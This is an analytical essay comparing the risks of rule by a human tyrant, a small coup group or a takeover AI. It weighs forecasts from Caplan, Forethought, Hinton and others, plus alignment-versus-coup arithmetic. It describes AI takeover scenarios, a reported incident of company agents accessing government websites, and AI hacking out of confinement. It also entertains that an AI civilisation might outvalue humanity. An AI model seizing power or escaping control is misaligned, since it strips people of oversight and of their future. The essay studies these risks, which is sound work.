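In the models, the best number of powerholders is between 10,000 and a million. Forethought's best guess is that the right number is higher, because the models leave out fairness and the bad character of people who seize power. The figures depend heavily on guesses, such as the share of people who are bodhisattvas, which Forethought puts anywhere from 1 in 4 to 1 in a million. At 1 in 4, even a single ruler would have a reasonable chance of being one. The essay also assumes that one moral view is correct and that twice as many resources produce twice as much value. Members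 of a group that staged a coup would probably be much more alike than random strangers, so ten plotters from the same company might add little more diversity than one.

Despite these doubts, the conclusion that a coup by a handful of people is much worse than a general rise in inequality seems fairly robust. It doesn't depend on any particular estimate, only on good values being uncommon and people with different values being able to make deals. This is also a reason to be wary of a kind dictator, because even if the dictator treated everyone alive very well, the future of the universe would depend on one person's values.

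### A human tyrant or an indifferent AI?

An indifferent AI that takes the cosmos and leaves Earth alone would almost certainly be better for the people on Earth than a human tyrant, since they would escape the tyrant's informers and prison camps. Whether it would also be better for the long-term future depends on what the AI and the tyrant would each do with the rest of the universe.

Most people value friendship, beauty, knowledge and children, so a human ruler who spread even a crude version of these to other galaxies might create a great deal of good. The ruler might also reconsider or decide to share power. An AI whose only goal was to calculate pi would turn the same galaxies into computers, which would be worth nothing if nobody was there to enjoy or suffer anything.

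On the other hand, a cruel ruler could do worse than nothing by filling the universe with misery. Let a universe put to the best use count as 1 and a universe of calculators as 0. If the ruler has a chance *g* of reaching the best use and a chance *b* of creating misery that counts as −*k*, the human is the better choice when

*g* > *bk*.

If *g* is 1 in 10,000, as in the example above, and *b* is 1 in a million, the human is better when *k* is less than 100. Someone who thinks a universe of torment would be more than 100 times as bad as the best universe would be good should prefer the calculators.

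The AI's own future might also have value, since the AI could build or become a civilisation of conscious beings who lived well. If this civilisation had even a 1% chance of being as good as the best universe, and no chance of being worse than nothing, the AI would score at least 0.01, which is a hundred times the human ruler's 0.0001. The result reverses if we drop the demanding standard that only one ruler in 10,000 would meet and count a decent future with many happy people as, say, half as good as the best, because an ordinary ruler might well achieve that. Much of the disagreement about human and AI rule is therefore about whether a merely good future is nearly as good as the best one or only a tiny fraction as good.

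Taken far enough, this way of thinking can make human survival seem unimportant. Teslo has overheard people in San Francisco say that it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better replaced them. Someone can believe that an AI civilisation might have great value and still reject this view, because the people alive now have claims of their own and nobody yet knows how to tell whether an AI is conscious, let alone happy.

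### Where the standards disagree

The table compares five outcomes. Negative liberty and non-domination have separate columns because they disagree about indifference.

| Outcome | Free from interference? | Free from domination? | Welfare of people alive | Long-term future |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A cruel ruler, forever | No | No | Terrible | Lost, or worse than lost |
| A cruel ruler who falls after 1,000 years | No | No, until the fall | Terrible, until the fall | Mostly still open |
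| A kind ruler who directs daily life, forever | No | No | Good | Depends on one person's values |
| An indifferent AI that takes the cosmos and leaves Earth alone | Mostly | No | Roughly what people can manage themselves | Lost, unless the AI's civilisation has value |
| An indifferent AI that also needs the Earth | No | No | Everyone may die | Lost, with the same exception |

Only non-domination treats all five alike for as long as the sovereign lasts. It therefore helps explain what they have in common, but it is a poor guide to choosing among them, because someone forced to pick a sovereign would also need to know about the camps and the hospitals.

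The sharpest conflict is between the cruel ruler who eventually falls and the indifferent AI that leaves the Earth alone. Anybody alive at the start would choose the AI. But at the rate of loss assumed earlier, one part in 5 billion a year, a thousand years of tyranny would cause the permanent loss of only about 1 part in 5 million of the reachable universe. If people then recovered their freedom, nearly all of it would still be open to them, whereas the AI would have taken almost all of it permanently. Someone who considered only the long-term future would therefore choose a thousand years of tyranny over a peaceful Earth. Very few people could accept that choice, and people would be right to hesitate, because they would be accepting certain terror for the sake of an uncertain recovery.

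## How likely are these outcomes?

A global sovereign has never existed, so nobody can calculate its probability from a historical record. The published estimates are personal judgements about several different events, and most depend on assumptions that people tend to leave out when they repeat the estimates.

### Rule by a few people

Caplan gives a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will arise within a thousand years and then last at least a thousand more. He calls this probability unconditional, so it doesn't assume that anyone builds superintelligence or solves alignment. He based it on what he knew when he wrote the chapter, and he admits that it involves guesswork.

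Caplan isn't very worried about this risk. In the same Econlib post, he writes that no sensible person loses sleep over a one-in-a-million lifetime threat, and that his own chapter shouldn't make anyone fear for their future. But if the 5% were spread evenly over the thousand years, the risk would be about 1 in 19,500 a year. Someone with 50 years left to live would have about a 1 in 400 chance of seeing such a regime begin, far more than one in a million. Caplan may expect most of the danger to come in later centuries, though superintelligence could make much of it come sooner.

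The Forethought essay that nonplus posted on 26 November 2026 gives a much higher probability, about 23%, for a different outcome, in which fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

nonplus attributes most of the 23% to routes that include a head of government. In one of the two likeliest, an autocracy pulls ahead of democratic countries in AI. In the other, a democracy's leader joins forces with a top AI company. Routes that involve only a company's leader add up to about 8%. If the routes don't overlap, heads of government account for between 11.5 and 15 of the 23 percentage points.

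The figure for company leaders is low mainly because nonplus expects their government to notice a company growing dangerously strong and to be able to intervene. If they team up with the head of government, intervention is much less likely, because the person best placed to stop the company is helping it. Courts, legislators and the company's own staff could still resist. An autocrat has fewer opponents at home but has to catch up with countries that have better chips.

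nonplus reached these figures by mixing gut estimates with a simple model, whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, and gives wide ranges around them. Errors can grow quickly in a model that multiplies its inputs. If a route needed four steps, each with a 60% chance once the earlier ones had happened, its probability would be 0.6⁴, or 13%. At 70% a step it would be 24%, and few people can tell a 60% hunch from a 70% one. Even so, a model makes disagreement easier, because a critic can dispute one input instead of the whole forecast.

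### Is 8% too low for companies?

The figure for companies depends heavily on how fast AI improves. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) points out that the top companies are only a few months apart, but that the same gap would matter far more if AI greatly accelerated AI research. If research went ten times faster, a three-month lead would equal thirty months of progress at the old pace.

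The army and police might then have to rely on one company's AI to protect them from everyone else's. The company might instead keep its best models to itself and develop weapons that threaten the American military.

A government may be able to stop a company but unwilling to do so. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) describes a "morally binding" commitment that AI executives and President Trump signed at the White House on 29 September. The commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and no public authority receives reports or can impose sanctions. This makes 8% look somewhat low, although a government that has chosen not to regulate a company still has an army and can reverse that decision.

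One reader of Cotra's essay thinks it much more likely that the government will partly or fully nationalise the companies. If that happened, much of the risk would move from company leaders to heads of government, and the total risk might hardly change.

A far more pessimistic LessWrong post, *concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, gives a probability of over 50% that the current trajectory leads by default to stable autocracy. In its simulation, automation displaces workers faster than public awareness, legislation and democratic pressure can respond, and after about 2027 it is too late to intervene. The post invites criticism of the model's assumptions and says that some of the model will turn out to be wrong. The 2027 date in particular deserves little confidence, because it depends on how quickly AI replaces workers, which economists can't forecast with any precision.

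### Different events, periods and conditions

Many of the best-known estimates concern extinction rather than rule by a superintelligence. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025) states MIRI's view that extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods. It also cites Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in AI, who gave a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity within 20 years and on another occasion put the "existential threat" at more than 50%.

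Hinton's figures don't necessarily conflict, because an existential threat can include futures in which people survive but permanently lose power, and the second figure isn't limited to a set period.

Similar estimates can also imply different levels of risk if they cover different periods. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports a departing Anthropic safety researcher's estimate for the next ten years. If the risk is the same every year, 10% over ten years is about 1% a year, while Hinton's 10% over twenty years is about 0.5%.

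| Estimate | Event | Period or condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Caplan, 5% | A world totalitarian government that lasts at least 1,000 years | Begins within 1,000 years |
| nonplus, 23% | Fewer than 25 people control the future | Superintelligence arrives this century and alignment is solved |
| LessWrong post, over 50% | Stable autocracy | The current trajectory continues |
| Hinton, 10% | AI wipes out humanity | Within 20 years |
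| Hinton, over 50% | An existential threat | No deadline |
| Departing Anthropic researcher, over 10% | AI kills everyone | Within 10 years |
| Greenblatt, 25% | Everyone dies within 300 years | Misaligned AI has already taken over |

Adding Caplan's 5% to the 23% would count some futures twice, because a clique that ran a worldwide police state for a thousand years would meet both definitions. Other futures would meet only one, such as rule by twenty kind people (the 23%) or by a totalitarian party run by a committee of two hundred (Caplan's 5%).

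The sum would also mix an unconditional probability with a conditional one. Suppose there is an 80% chance that superintelligence arrives this century, and a 50% chance that someone solves alignment if it does. The unconditional chance of small-group rule by this route is then 0.23 × 0.8 × 0.5, or about 9%.

### Human rule and AI rule together

As a simple illustration, we can combine some of these figures if we assume that superintelligence arrives this century. Let *a* be the chance that someone solves alignment, and *t* the chance of an AI takeover if nobody does. The chance of rule by fewer than 25 people is then 0.23*a*, and the chance of rule by AI is (1 − *a*)*t*. On Greenblatt's estimate, a quarter of the AI takeovers end in extinction. The table uses a made-up value of 50% for *t*.

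| Outcome | If *a* is 30% | If *a* is 80% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer than 25 people rule | 7% | 18% |
| AI rules | 35% | 10% |
| – and everyone dies | 9% | 2.5% |
| – and some people survive | 26% | 7.5% |
| Neither | 58% | 72% |

Better alignment makes AI rule much less likely and rule by a small group of people more likely. The two are equally likely when *a* is *t*/(*t* + 0.23), or about 68% here, and above that a small group is the bigger danger. Davidson and colleagues consider AI-enabled coups about as important as AI takeover but much more neglected, which would make sense for anyone fairly optimistic about alignment.

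The combined chance of either kind of rule falls from 42% to 28% in this example, but it wouldn't always fall. It equals *t* − *a*(*t* − 0.23), so solving alignment reduces it only if *t* is above 23%. If *t* were 10%, raising *a* from 30% to 80% would increase the combined chance from 14% to 20%. This is a reason to work on preventing coups as well as on alignment, since better safeguards could lower the 23%.

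The illustration makes the two kinds of rule look more separate than they would be. *New 80k problem profile*, a forum post about 80,000 Hours' article on the subject, mentions the complaint that most takeovers would involve both humans and AIs seeking power, so it would be hard to tell at the time who was winning. Some people also complain that it hardly matters who wins, because most of the future's value is lost either way.

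The chances of solving alignment and of a coup may not be independent. An intense race between companies would leave less time for alignment research and might also give the winner a bigger lead, so worlds where somebody solves alignment may be those with a calmer race, where a coup is less likely. Several AIs could also take over together without forming a single sovereign.

### Total control or indifference?

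None of these estimates gives separate probabilities for survivors living under total control and under indifference. *Possible Futures* (Borretti, 2026) draws part of this distinction by separating futures in which an unaligned AI is fatal to humans from those in which it is benign enough to stay out of their way. But the paper gives no probabilities, and its benign AI isn't strictly indifferent because it cares about people a little.

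Other estimates also don't fully separate death from survival under AI control. Levin's 29% covers both extinction and a future in which a few people survive in something like a zoo. Greenblatt counts people who are drastically changed against their will as dead, so his figure for survivors leaves out some of the worst kinds of control.

The missing figure could change the conclusion. Suppose half of small ruling groups would impose total control, but only a tenth of the AIs that let people survive would. (Both fractions are invented.) In the illustration above, the chance of total control is then

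- with *a* at 30%: 0.5 × 6.9% + 0.1 × 26.25% ≈ 6%
- with *a* at 80%: 0.5 × 18.4% + 0.1 × 7.5% ≈ 10%

Solving alignment would make a sovereign less likely overall, but it could make a totalitarian one more likely if human rulers were sufficiently more likely than AI rulers to impose total control. If half of each kind would do so, solving alignment would lower the chance of total control from about 17% to 13%. Someone who mainly fears a worldwide police state therefore needs to know how human and AI rulers would differ in this respect, and nobody has produced well-supported estimates of that.

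### A future that nobody chooses

The "neither" row includes free societies, but it also includes futures that Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* calls evolutionary, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen, so the row isn't necessarily good news. Assadi's historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but more of them lived on any given piece of land, so they tended to win the fights over it. After thousands of years almost everyone was a farmer, though no one had decided that they should be.

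A world government could prevent an evolutionary future by banning practices that people dislike but that help whoever adopts them. Strong coordination among separate powers could do the same. So could weapons and defences that made territory easy to hold, because communities could then ignore the competition. If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three are missing, multiplying the chances that each is missing gives a lower limit on its probability.

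Suppose each of the three safeguards has a 40% chance of appearing if the earlier ones haven't. The chance that all three are missing is then 0.6³, or about 22%. For that to fall below 1%, each safeguard would need about a 79% chance of appearing. Assadi argues only that someone has to be very confident about at least one of these safeguards to dismiss the possibility, and doesn't argue for particular numbers.

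One of the three safeguards, world government, is the institution Caplan fears most. He warns in his chapter that exaggerated fears of catastrophe could lead people to create a world government, which might then turn totalitarian. Using this safeguard to reduce the risk of a future nobody chose could therefore increase the risk that a single government imposes its choice on everyone.

### Who benefits from the forecasts?

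O'Sullivan (2025), a lecturer at University College Cork, argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that much talk of superintelligence is "politics masked as predictions". Some of the loudest warnings come from people building the technology, such as Sam Altman and Elon Musk, and present them as reluctant guardians who need huge investment, light regulation and concentrated authority. Meanwhile, the public pays less attention to harms already happening, such as algorithms that direct every movement of an Amazon warehouse worker.

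Talk of inevitability also helps them. The laboratory employee Teslo met in San Francisco described superintelligence as something "we cannot stop at this point". People who believe this may give up on stopping it and argue only about who should be in charge. Caplan, who thinks governments should often do nothing, and O'Sullivan, who thinks existing labour protections are inadequate, both suspect that fear of a future catastrophe can help someone gain power now.

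This is a good reason to be sceptical of forecasts from AI companies, but it doesn't show that the forecasts are wrong, because a claim can be both convenient and true. It also applies poorly to some forecasters. MIRI campaigns against building superintelligence at all, and the researcher who gave the figure of more than 10% was leaving Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. O'Sullivan's complaint that the danger is theoretical has also become weaker now that a failure of control has occurred, though it was far short of a takeover. Görgen reports that OpenAI confirmed its agents had accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission in mid-2026.

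Matthew Butterick (2026), in *Big AI to humanity*, objects that science-fiction scenarios mainly give people a way to express fear and don't point to realistic policy changes. Butterick represents plaintiffs in eight copyright cases over AI training, so he has a stake in which harms get attention. He doesn't dismiss catastrophe. He thinks alignment failures are a likelier cause than a malignant machine, and he finds it plausible that AI systems could hack their way out of confinement. His criticism applies better to vivid stories than to estimates like the 23%, from which readers can at least tell whose power needs limiting.

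Sienicki and Sienicki make a more technical criticism. They break each path to catastrophe into steps and say that every step needs its own argument, because evidence for one doesn't automatically support the rest. For example, handing important decisions to AI doesn't by itself establish permanent disempowerment, since people may keep the right to overrule the systems, the ability to replace them, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Anyone who claims the disempowerment is permanent has to explain how all of these would fail. Sienicki and Sienicki give no probability of their own.

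The same demand applies to a small group that seizes power. Even if 25 people could take over the leading country, they might not control the future, because they might lose power again. The arguments about lock-in are meant to show that a ruler would keep power, but they mostly start by assuming that no one can challenge the ruler.

### What would change the estimates

The speed of AI progress is probably the most important thing to watch. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) lists "not much" as a possible result of building AGI. Bottlenecks might slow further progress, competitors might soon catch up, and real-world effects might take a long time to arrive. If human-level AI came and the leading companies stayed a few months apart in capability, all estimates of the probability of sudden takeover should fall.

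Such evidence would usually move a careful forecaster only part of the way. Suppose that small-group rule has a 35% chance if progress is very fast and 11% if it's slow, and that the two speeds are equally likely, which gives 23% overall. Then the leading company's advantage starts to widen, and this is three times as likely in the fast case. The chance of fast progress rises to 75%, and the estimate becomes

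0.75 × 35% + 0.25 × 11% = 29%.

Cotra's argument suggests watching for a gap between the models companies use internally and the models they sell. If a company used a much stronger model internally for a year, outsiders would know less about what it could do and have less to defend themselves with. Cotra is interested in requiring companies to sell any model they use internally, and to train their models to obey the law instead of the company. Such laws would be evidence for a lower probability, provided an independent body checked compliance.

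Economic shares change more slowly but are easier to measure. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no country now earns more than a quarter of the world's GDP, and no company earns even 1%. The AI industry is much more concentrated. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 83% by value in early 2026, and says that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. A government can regulate a few large suppliers more easily than hundreds of small ones, but a head of government can also take them over more easily, so a rise in these shares is more worrying where courts and legislatures are weak.

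Progress on alignment, as in the illustration above, would lower the estimates for AI rule and raise those for human rule. Dickens (2026), in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, argues that once superintelligence exists, people will keep their civil liberties only if whoever controls it allows them to. Dickens would prefer to pause frontier AI development, but suggests that a gradual process might keep power balanced if AI becomes widely available. But spreading AI also increases the risk of catastrophe from competition. Sharing access could therefore make rule by 25 people less likely and war between well-armed rivals more likely.
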